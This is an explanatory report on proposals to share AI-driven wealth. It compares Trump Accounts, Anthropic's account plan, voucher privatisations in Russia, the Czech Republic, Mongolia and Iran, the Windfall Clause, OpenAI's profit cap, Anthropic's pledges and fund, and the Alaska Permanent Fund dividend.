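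Recipients have unusually little choice. *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) explains that families can't decline the shares. They generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A takeover might allow an earlier sale, but fear that the company is about to collapse would not. A trustee that sells too soon must buy back the same number of shares.

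The Treasury explains the rule by saying donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". Donors have other reasons to like the rule. It stops millions of families from selling at once and pushing the price down. Lake (2026) also writes in *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* that donors can give away their own company's stock tax-efficiently if they go through a charity. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that families choose neither the asset nor when to sell it.

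The gifts would bring almost no control over SpaceX. Musk's October promise would cover about 72 million children but take only about 1% of the roughly 6.42 billion shares he owned in June. *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Class A shares, the kind being donated, carry one vote each, while Musk, Shotwell and other executives also own Class B shares, which carry more. Even if all the children's shares were voted the same way, they would be very unlikely to change the result.

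The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The law that created the accounts requires them to invest in index funds. The Treasury argues that a gift of stock is different because nobody uses money from the account to buy it, but a court could decide that holding the stock is still an investment.

### Anthropic's plan for wider accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed making the children's accounts permanent and opening them to adults. The accounts would go first to young people starting work and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining, relocation and professional qualifications. Anthropic wants this to begin while unemployment is still around 5%, because the deposits need time to grow. It admits that they would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, and proposes separate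 income support for them.

Anthropic also wants policymakers to let people fund the accounts with shares in AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, it complains that the existing accounts can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". American index funds own plenty of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, so that was never quite right. The complaint better fit developers that had not yet sold shares to the public, which included Anthropic. But Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, raising about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). At least two of the approved funds aim to own every listed American company, so children who hold them should soon own a little of Anthropic.

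The accounts would still get only a tiny part of each company this way. Direct gifts or a tax paid in shares could give them a larger part, but that would tie more of a family's savings to one industry.

| | Berggruen and Gardels | Trump Accounts | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | All citizens | Children under 18 with a Social Security number | Children, then exposed workers, then all working-age adults |
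| Seed money | Several options, including a $1,000 loan | $1,000 for citizens born 2025–2028, if a parent asks | No amount given |
| Permitted assets | Varied investments in a pooled fund | US share index funds, plus donated stock | Index funds and shares in AI companies |
| Lock-up | Depends on the version | Until the end of the year the child turns 17, then a possible tax penalty | Withdrawals for retraining and similar costs |
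| Who votes the shares | Not stated | Fund managers, for index funds | Not stated |

None of these plans gives citizens a practical way to vote together or settles what should happen when millions of adults can sell their shares. Governments in Russia, Czechoslovakia, Mongolia and Iran have had to deal with the question about selling after giving most of their citizens shares in state industries.

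### Russia, 1992 to 1994

In October 1992 the Russian government began offering every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. About 144 million people collected one for a fee of 25 roubles. They could exchange it for shares at auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it to anybody for cash.

At first 10,000 roubles was about a month's average wage. Inflation was extremely high, and by early 1993 people were selling vouchers for around 4,000 roubles, closer to a week's pay. The price recovered to about $20 before the programme ended in mid-1994. Estimates vary, but between a quarter and a third of Russians seem to have sold their vouchers. Roughly another third handed theirs to some 600 investment funds, many of which later failed or disappeared.

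Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who advised the Russian government, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that at these prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about the value of one large American company. The prices were low partly because buyers doubted that a shareholder in a Russian factory would ever receive any of its profits.

Control became concentrated less because citizens sold their vouchers than because the government let managers and workers buy 51% of their company's voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid. About three-quarters of companies chose this option, and by 1994 insiders owned about two-thirds of the average privatised company. Workers formally held many of these shares, but they depended on the managers for their jobs and rarely voted against them. Managers and outside investors bought many of the workers' shares over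 the following years. In a separate deal in 1995 and 1996, a few bankers gained control of some of the most valuable companies, including the oil company Yukos, by lending the government money against its shares in them.

Russians who sold their vouchers now receive nothing, as do most of those who put theirs in the funds. People who exchanged a voucher for shares in the gas company Gazprom and kept them did much better, especially outside Moscow. A voucher bought about 30 Gazprom shares in Moscow and reportedly as many as 6,000 in the Perm region, where fewer people were bidding.

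### Czechoslovakia and the Czech Republic, 1992 to 1994

Adults in Czechoslovakia could buy a booklet of voucher points for 1,035 crowns, about a week's average wage, and use the points to bid for shares in state companies. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992. After the country split, around 6 million Czechs took part in a second.

Few people knew how to choose among more than a thousand companies, so most let investment funds choose for them. The funds collected over 70% of the points in the first round. The best known were the Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university. Their founder, Viktor Kožený, promised to pay investors ten times what the booklet had cost if they wanted to sell after a year and a day. More than 800,000 people signed up. Other funds made similar offers, typically of 10,000 crowns (about $350) or more. Many people accepted, though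 there seems to be no reliable count.

Banks managed most of the other large funds, and the state still owned big stakes in the banks. A Czech who had put her points into a bank's fund could therefore own part of a company that the state still influenced through the bank. The fund's managers voted the shares, and small investors could hardly ever replace those managers. The funds' own shares often traded for less than half the value of their investments.

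Some managers also stripped the companies they controlled, for example by selling assets cheaply to their own businesses, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling". Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him in absentia of fraud. A 1998 law required the funds to let investors cash out at close to the value of the underlying assets, which helped those who had not yet sold. The programme itself pays people nothing today, and anyone who still earns income from it does so as an ordinary shareholder.

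The Czech case shows that citizens can lose control without selling anything. Most gave up their votes when they handed over their points, before they owned any shares.

### Mongolia's coal shares

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, both main parties promised every citizen a large cash payment from the country's minerals. The government later met part of this promise with shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that owns much of a huge coal deposit in the Gobi desert. Most citizens ended up with 1,072 shares. The government valued them at 933 tögrög each, or 1 million tögrög in all, which was about $750 in 2012. Children born after a cut-off date that spring got none.

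Citizens could not sell their shares on the stock market because the government kept postponing the company's listing. The government did buy shares back at the official price from some groups, mainly pensioners and disabled people, and it paid some students' tuition in exchange for theirs. Roughly 2.5 million people kept all 1,072 of their shares.

People who kept their shares waited a long time for any income. A Chinese coal buyer had paid the company in advance, and the government used part of the money for cash handouts. The company then had to repay the advance in coal when prices were low. Around the start of 2021, the public received a dividend of 96,480 tögrög per person, or about $34. Later payments have been larger in good years for coal, but they are still small compared with a wage.

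The state still owns most of the company and runs it. In December 2022, thousands of Mongolians protested in the capital's main square over allegations that officials and their associates had stolen coal exports worth billions of dollars. Most of the protesters probably owned shares in the company at the centre of the scandal, but those shares gave them no practical way to remove its directors.

### Iran's Justice Shares

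Iran began distributing Justice Shares in 2006. About 49 million people, more than half the population, eventually received a stake in a portfolio of several dozen state companies. Most stakes had an official starting value of a little over 5 million rials, then about $550, and the poorest households got larger ones. The government kept the dividends for about ten years as payment for the shares, with a discount for the poorest, so many holders received little or no cash before 2017.

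Iranians who were given shares could not sell them, and provincial investment companies held the shares for them. Officials in effect decided how to vote the shares. Iran privatised other companies in the same period, and the sociologist Kevan Harris argued in *The Rise of the Subcontractor State* (2013) that most of these went to pension funds, foundations and military contractors with close ties to the state.

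In 2020, during a stock market boom, the government let people take direct ownership. About 19 million did. The other 30 million, many of whom did not respond, stayed with the provincial companies. Direct owners could at first sell 30% of their shares, and later more. A typical portfolio was then worth several hundred dollars, and only a minority seem to have sold. The market peaked in August and fell around 40% within a few months. The authorities then stopped sales to keep prices from falling further, and left the restriction in place for years. Holders have since received dividends in most years, worth very roughly $10 to $40 at market exchange rates.

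### Should citizens be able to sell?

Shares that people can sell tend to end up with a few owners, because poorer holders need cash and richer ones have money to invest. If people can't sell, whoever administers the shares may keep control. The four cases broadly fit this pattern, but selling explains less of the outcome than one might expect. Russian managers began with a legal advantage unrelated to poor people selling vouchers, and Czech fund managers gained control of shares that citizens still owned.

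Mongolia and Iran kept ownership widespread by restricting sales, and their citizens still receive something, while most Russians don't. But neither government gave small holders a vote they could use against it. The two cases show that a government can ban sales and keep control itself, and that citizens who can neither sell nor vote have little way to object. They don't show that the ban itself takes control away from citizens. No government in these four cases tried shares that citizens could vote but never sell.

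Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny defended free sale, arguing that vouchers people could sell gave the poor something of value immediately. Free sale also let investors collect a block of shares large enough to challenge bad managers, which thousands of scattered owners could not do. On this view, some concentration of ownership is desirable because a company needs an owner with a strong reason to watch it. A ban on selling also traps families in one risky asset, as the SpaceX gifts may do, and leaves no market price for judging the company.

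Their argument works best where courts protect the remaining small shareholders. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, lawyers who had worked on Russian reforms, argued in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that many of the people who gained control of companies found it easier to loot them than to improve them. Russia lacked the courts and regulators to stop the looting.

American citizens selling shares in AI companies today would be in a much better position than Russians were in 1993, because they could look up a market price and would probably get it. But a fair price doesn't prevent ownership from becoming concentrated. If half the population sold their shares to pay rent, richer people and investment companies would end up owning them, even if nobody had cheated anyone. Trammell and Ho's point about the harm to neighbours applies here too.

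A lock-up would delay sales but not prevent them. Americans whose accounts open at 18 would be able to sell just as they start paying for education and housing. If their wages had also collapsed by then, many would have to sell. Gardels's 20-year lock-up would protect the shares for longer, but it would keep people from using them if they lost their jobs in the fifth year. Anthropic's exceptions for retraining and relocation would help with that, but each withdrawal would leave the account holder owning less.

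A government could let citizens sell or borrow against their future dividends but not transfer their votes, so that citizens who sold their dividends would keep some control. The votes would still have little effect unless citizens had a way to use them together, and people who no longer received any of the profits might not bother to vote.

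## What do AI developers' pledges to share a windfall commit them to?

Most of the plans described so far rely on a government to tax companies or pay into accounts. Some AI developers and their founders have promised to give away part of their future wealth, though no law requires it. They give up little by making such a promise while the wealth is hypothetical, so its value depends on whether anyone can hold them to it later.

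### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the most detailed design. A developer would sign a commitment before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits. If the profits came, it would have to donate part of them to benefit humanity in general.

The Clause measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates rise in bands, like those of an income tax. The middle column of the table assumes world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

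| Yearly profit as a share of gross world product | The same band in dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the last $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is about $251 billion, or 10.5% of its profit. Divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, that would be about $30 each.

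The 1% band would raise little money, but O'Keefe and colleagues include it so that a company can show it intends to pay and everyone can test the system before large sums depend on it. They also keep every rate well below 100%, so that a company always gains by earning more.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned enough in 2025 to pass the lowest threshold. Its profit was about $132 billion, while 0.1% of world output was about $117 billion, so it would have owed roughly $150 million under the Clause. Anthropic would have owed nothing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), so it would have been far below the threshold even if all of that had been profit. Yet investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in November. Because share prices reflect profits that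 people expect years from now, shareholders can become very rich long before a promise based on profits pays anybody else.

### Could directors sign it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the directors of an American company can agree to the Clause without breaking their duty to act in the company's interests, even though it could mean giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. They say courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare the Clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at about $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay in 2005, but the board was free to grant the options because they were worth little at the time.

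"The Windfall Clause" argues that signing a pledge early would be cheap, using the example of a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If the company succeeded, it would owe $488 billion every year from then on. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, the paper puts the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The paper's stated assumptions seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

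The expected cost rises steeply as the profits become more likely and less distant. For a company with a 20% chance of owing the same yearly sum starting in ten years, it would be around $400 billion. A board signing today would therefore find it harder to call the Clause a modest donation than one signing in 2019.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to share a windfall than most companies because both are now public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Public benefit status makes a large gift easier to defend in court, but it doesn't give the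 public a right to demand one. Under Delaware law, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors for failing to balance these interests.

### Could anyone enforce it?

The Clause would be a contract between the developer and a recipient of the money, such as a charity or trust, which could sue if the developer didn't pay. The people the money was meant to help generally could not sue, because a contract to benefit everybody gives no particular person a claim.

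O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would evade the Clause through loopholes or creative accounting. For example, a developer might move its most profitable work into a related company that hadn't signed, or keep reinvesting in ways that reduced its reported profit. Careful drafting and monitoring would help, but O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the Clause alone can't stop a company determined to break its word.

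Winning a lawsuit might not be enough either. Courts usually order compensation for a broken contract, and only sometimes order the party that broke it to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, recommends that the Clause name specific performance as the main remedy. It also recommends that the developer promise a unique class of shares instead of money. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side couldn't buy elsewhere. Shares would also deal with the delay between high share prices and high profits, since the recipient would own something valuable as soon as the company issued them.

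What a pledge commits a developer to may vary by country. *England & Wales & Windfalls* compares English law with Delaware's and finds several differences that could make the Windfall Clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom. For example, English courts don't normally treat a promise of a gift as a contract. The recipient has to give something in return, or the company has to make the promise in a formal document called a deed.

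No major AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. But OpenAI adopted a similar commitment, stricter in one respect, in the same year that O'Keefe and colleagues published the proposal.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that investors could buy into for a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. The nonprofit would receive 100% of any returns above the limits, to use for the public interest, compared with a top rate of 50% in the Windfall Clause.

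OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was more than a statement of intent, because it was part of the agreements that governed the company. But the parties to those agreements could change them. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would become about 620 times after ten years.

New investors then pressed OpenAI to remove the cap. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. *Breaking down Anthropic's ownership*, from the investment newsletter Market Memo, gives a more commercial explanation, that the structure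 was too complex for ordinary capital markets.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. It first negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. SoftBank could threaten to withhold $20 billion, but the people who were supposed to receive the profits above the cap had no comparable leverage and no vote on the change.

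### What the OpenAI Foundation received

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion in place of its claim on profits above the cap. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion, which implies that the Foundation had about 26%. The Foundation also kept control of the company's board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The milestone is a more than tenfold increase in the share price after 15 years.

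Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the total of the investors' limits, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company produced $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. The two arrangements would pay the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake plus the value of the extra shares.

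The Foundation therefore did better in the ordinary outcomes and much worse in the extreme ones, in which one company earns a large part of the world's income and most people would have lost their wages. The cap would have been far better insurance against that loss if it had survived until the money arrived, but the 2025 negotiations are a good reason to doubt that it would have.

At the end of 2025, the date of the most recent official valuation, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI has sold new shares since then, so the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen, even if the value of its stake has risen.

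The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI, but it has set no deadline (Fortune, 2026). The full $25 billion would be 15% of the Foundation's assets, or about $3 for each person in the world. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Because the Foundation is legally a public charity, it is exempt from the American rule that most private foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion in its case.

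### Anthropic's founders, employees and fund

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges were worth $112 billion at the $83 price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei explained why in a January essay, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

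Nothing obliges the founders to keep their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much each time or to whom. The terms of the share sale also prevent them from selling or giving away most of their shares for up to a year. None of this suggests that they are insincere, but a founder who changed their mind, or an heir who disagreed, would be free to keep the money.

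The pledges would also transfer much less control than wealth. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of their original shares and still help decide how to use the founders' special block of votes.

Anthropic's employees have made firmer commitments. About half of them are in a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated in November that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. Many employees use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. They can't take back shares they have put into such an account, but the charity may hold the shares for years before making any grants.

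The company has also made its own gift. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval. Canelakes reports that the company contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November. The fund could make large donations to charities or, as Anthropic puts it, "direct distributions to specific populations", perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI.

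Its design resembles the Windfall Clause in that the public's share can grow as the company does. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, its board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 share price, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The wording leaves the size of later steps unclear. If each step is half of the original $83, a tenfold rise in the share price would allow 18 steps and bring the fund to as much as 41%. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the same rise would allow only five steps and bring it to at most 15%.

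Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, which it set up as a company rather than a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money. Anthropic has since promised more details. Until the fund gives shares or cash to somebody outside, the transfer is like a person moving savings into a separate account marked for charity.

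### How binding each promise is

The table ranks these promises from weakest to strongest by how hard it would be for the giver to keep the wealth.

| Promise | Legal form | Who could object if the giver backed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Statement of intent | Nobody with a legal claim |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion in spending | Statement of intent by a charity | Attorneys general can police misuse of its assets, but probably not hold it to this sum |
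| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Shares in a subsidiary that Anthropic owns | Mainly Anthropic's own board and shareholders |
| Windfall Clause | Contract, which no major developer is known to have signed | The body due to receive the money |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025 | Term in the company's governing agreements | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Shares a separate charity already owns | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
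| Employees' gifts to donor-advised funds | Shares an outside charity already owns | The charity that owns them |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A contract with a determined and well-funded recipient could be stronger than the profit cap, because the nonprofit that benefited from the cap was closely tied to the company that wanted to remove it. Anthropic could take back what it put in its fund, but doing so openly after promising the shares to the public would damage its reputation.

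### The case for asking early

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than a private promise. They defend the Clause mainly on practical grounds, because it requires persuading a few companies, whereas a large new tax requires a political majority. Companies may also agree more readily before anybody knows which of them will win, since each is giving up only a small chance of a fortune.

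Events since 2019 partly support them. Sanders's bill has not moved since June, while the OpenAI Foundation already owns shares worth more than $140 billion. It owns them largely because of the profit cap, so an early promise can be valuable even if the company later renegotiates it. The cap is gone, but if the nonprofit had given up its claim to profits above the cap in 2019, it would have had much less to bargain with in 2025.

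But the same history shows why a promise that costs little when it is made may not last. OpenAI's cap cost investors almost nothing when few people expected it to matter. Once it looked likely to cost them a lot, they had a strong reason to want it removed and enough money to insist. A company that signed the Windfall Clause would face the same pressure as its profits approached 1% of gross world product, where the clause's rate rises from 1% to 20%.

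Anthropic's pledge complicates the claim that a company will promise to share a windfall only while the promise costs it little. Anthropic set aside its 5% when the shares were already worth tens of billions of dollars. However, it kept ownership of the fund and discretion over any increase, both of which an early, binding contract would have taken away.

It is hard to know whether voluntary promises make taxes more or less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the Windfall Clause would encourage people to consider other solutions, including taxes. But a government could equally point to generous companies as a reason not to tax them.

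### People in countries without an AI developer

Sanders's fund would pay people in America, and Trump Accounts require a US Social Security number. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. Many of them may lose work to American or Chinese AI, and their governments can't easily tax the companies that make it.

O'Keefe and colleagues see global reach as one of the Clause's main advantages over most taxes, partly because money does more good in poorer countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds an argument from fairness. AI systems learned from writing and other work that people produced over centuries, so sharing the profits would compensate them for it. People all over the world contributed to that work, so it is hard to justify paying only Americans.

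Even modest sums would matter if the poorest people received them first. In the earlier example, $251 billion came to $30 for each person in the world. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would come to about $310 each, more than three months' income at that poverty line. It would buy even more than that, because the line is adjusted for American prices and most things cost less in poor countries.

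O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Clause could excuse a company from paying if its taxes and its payments under the Clause together became too heavy. This is a weakness, because a US government that taxed AI profits heavily for its own citizens could then use up most of the money the Clause would have sent abroad. How much the rest of the world received would depend on how heavily the company's home country taxed it.

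Others have proposed sharing the technology instead of the profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the UN's AI advisory body supports benefit sharing to promote sustainable development and countries' control over their own future. Richer countries could, for example, subsidise access to AI models or help poorer ones build data centres. According to an essay from the Windfall Trust, some improvements in health, education and energy are likely to spread through ordinary trade, but this won't be enough to ensure that the poorest people benefit. Where a country relies on cheap access to somebody else's model, the provider or its government can also switch it off.

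*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who gains from AI. Each has a reason to favour its allies over the poorest countries. A government without an AI industry could try to tax foreign companies on what they sell to its citizens, but Canada dropped its 3% tax on large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government can also buy AI shares on the stock market, as Norway's fund does, but most of the countries that would need the income do not have money to invest.

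### Could everyone own part of a global fund?

The Windfall Trust started as an idea for a fund in which "everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share", as described by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. *Windfall Trust*, a talk by Yelizarova, describes how the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise the minimum over time. Developers that signed a Windfall Clause could pay into the fund.

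An entitlement of this kind would differ from all the pledges above. People who might receive a grant from the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's fund can't demand one or sue if the money goes to others. But if a trust owed each person a definite share, they could in principle sue the trustees for it.

Ordinary trust law makes this difficult on a global scale. In the 1980s an English court struck down a trust for the roughly 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire because there were too many of them for it to work. A fund with equal shares for everyone might fare better, since that trust let its managers choose whom to pay, but it would need a reliable list of several billion people. A charitable trust needs no such list, but a public official usually enforces it, and the beneficiaries have no shares of their own. Yelizarova considered several other legal forms, including a Guernsey trust,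 a Swiss association and a waqf, the permanent endowment of Islamic law.

The fund does not appear to exist yet. On the newsletter Cheng runs, the Windfall Trust now describes itself as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI. It mainly publishes research and commentary. Even a well-drafted trust would have nothing to distribute until a developer gave it shares or signed a contract to pay it.

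## What has the Alaska Permanent Fund shown?

None of the American AI funds proposed so far has paid a dividend, but the Alaska Permanent Fund has paid one to nearly every resident of the state each year since 1982. OpenAI executives have suggested it as a model. The governor who founded it hoped the payments would make residents a constituency that defended the fund, so its history is a rare test of whether a shared income gives people political strength.

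### Principal and earnings

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases for $900 million. The state spent the money within a few years, and many residents thought it had wasted most of it. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one for a constitutional amendment to create a permanent fund. According to the ballot summary, the fund would receive at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income (reproduced in Commonwealth North, 2026). State law later raised the share to 50% for newer leases.

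The fund has two parts, the principal and an earnings reserve. The constitution lets the state use the principal only for investments that produce income, so legislators can't spend it without another amendment, which needs two-thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters. The earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by an ordinary majority, receives the fund's realised profits: interest, rents, share dividends and gains on assets the fund has sold. At the end of June 2026 the principal was worth $73.7 billion, including gains on investments it still held, and the earnings reserve about $18.2 billion, according to *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state body that invests the money.

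The constitution doesn't protect the principal from inflation. All realised gains go to the earnings reserve, so the principal keeps its buying power only if legislators move some money back each year. They moved nothing for the year to June 2026, when offsetting inflation would have taken about $1.5 billion.

### How much should the dividend be?

Alaska has two laws that bear on this, and they don't fit together well. The older one, from 1982, sets the dividend by formula. The corporation takes 21% of the fund's total realised income over the last five years, slightly more than one average year's income. The state divides half of that among everyone eligible as dividends.

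The 2026 dividend is a good example. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* puts realised income for the five years to June 2025 at $25.0 billion. Moving the window forward a year replaces the $8.0 billion for 2021, given in the corporation's *APFC History and Projections* (2021), with $8.2 billion for 2026, which brings the total to $25.2 billion. Of this, 21% is $5.3 billion, and half of that is $2.65 billion. The formula also has a ceiling to stop it from emptying the earnings reserve, but $5.3 billion was well below it.

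Legislators set aside $674 million, according to Legislative Finance Division (2026), the legislature's budget analysts. That covered a dividend of $1,000 per person, administration and some related costs. At the same ratio, $2.65 billion would have paid about $3,900 each.

The newer law, from 2018, limits the total the state can take from the earnings reserve. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years. For the budget year that began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, so the state could take $4.0 billion. The limit is easier to predict than realised income, which depends on when the fund's managers sell assets.

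The $4.0 billion goes into the state's general budget, which pays for schools, health care and prisons as well as dividends. The 2018 law didn't set the share residents should get, and it didn't repeal the old formula. In 2026, 17% of the money went to dividends, compared with about two-thirds if the state had followed the formula.

### Hammond's constituency

Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, wrote to legislators in 1976 that oil revenue belonged to future Alaskans as well as living ones. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* quotes the letter and adds that he wanted to curb wasteful spending. The letter doesn't mention the political purpose that Hammond later gave for the dividend.

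In his memoir, *Tales of Alaska's Bush Rat Governor* (1994), Hammond argued that a savings fund needs people who will notice if it disappears. A group that wants a dam or a subsidy will lobby hard for the fund's money, while hardly anybody will lobby to leave it alone. A yearly cheque, which Hammond described as setting collective greed against selective greed, would give every resident a personal reason to object to such spending.

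Governor Jay Hammond thought of residents as shareholders, and an early version of the idea was called Alaska, Inc. The first plan, in 1980, paid people more the longer they had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers, so in 1982 everyone got the same $1,000. Alaskans received only one of the three rights in an ordinary share, something like the right to income. They can't sell their place in the fund or leave it to their children, and they lose it if they move away.

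### From the 1999 vote to the 2016 veto

For more than thirty years, Hammond seemed to be right. The state paid the formula dividend every year through 2015, although legislators had to approve the money each time and could have spent it on something else.

Voters showed their strength most clearly in September 1999. Oil prices had been very low, and the state asked them whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. Under the proposal, dividends and inflation protection would come first, but about 83% voted no. The vote was only advisory, but no governor or legislature cut the dividend for the next 16 years.

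Then the price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in 2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. Alaska, which has no state income tax or statewide sales tax, faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million, and each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. Overriding the veto would have taken three-quarters of all legislators, who met in July but never voted on it.

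Alaska's governor can reduce an item in the budget but can't redirect the money, so the other $666 million stayed in the earnings reserve. The veto therefore left the fund with more money in the short run. Hammond had assumed that people who wanted to protect their cheque would also protect the fund, but here the two aims conflicted.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state from permanently reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its drafters wanted legislators to weigh every need against the others each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund, but said its income would go to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should move automatically, without the governor's control.

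The court disagreed in August 2017. It read the exception as covering money that goes into the fund but not money that comes out, and it found no sign that voters in 1976 had meant to give up yearly control of the income. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Alaskans had relied on the formula for a generation, but it gave them no claim that a court would enforce.

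### What Alaskans have received since

No dividend since 2015 has matched the formula. The table compares some of the payments with what it would have produced.

| Year | Paid to each resident | Formula amount | Share of formula paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | All |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 | About half |
| 2024 | $1,702 | About $3,500 | About half |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,900 | About a quarter |
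| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,900 | Just under a third |

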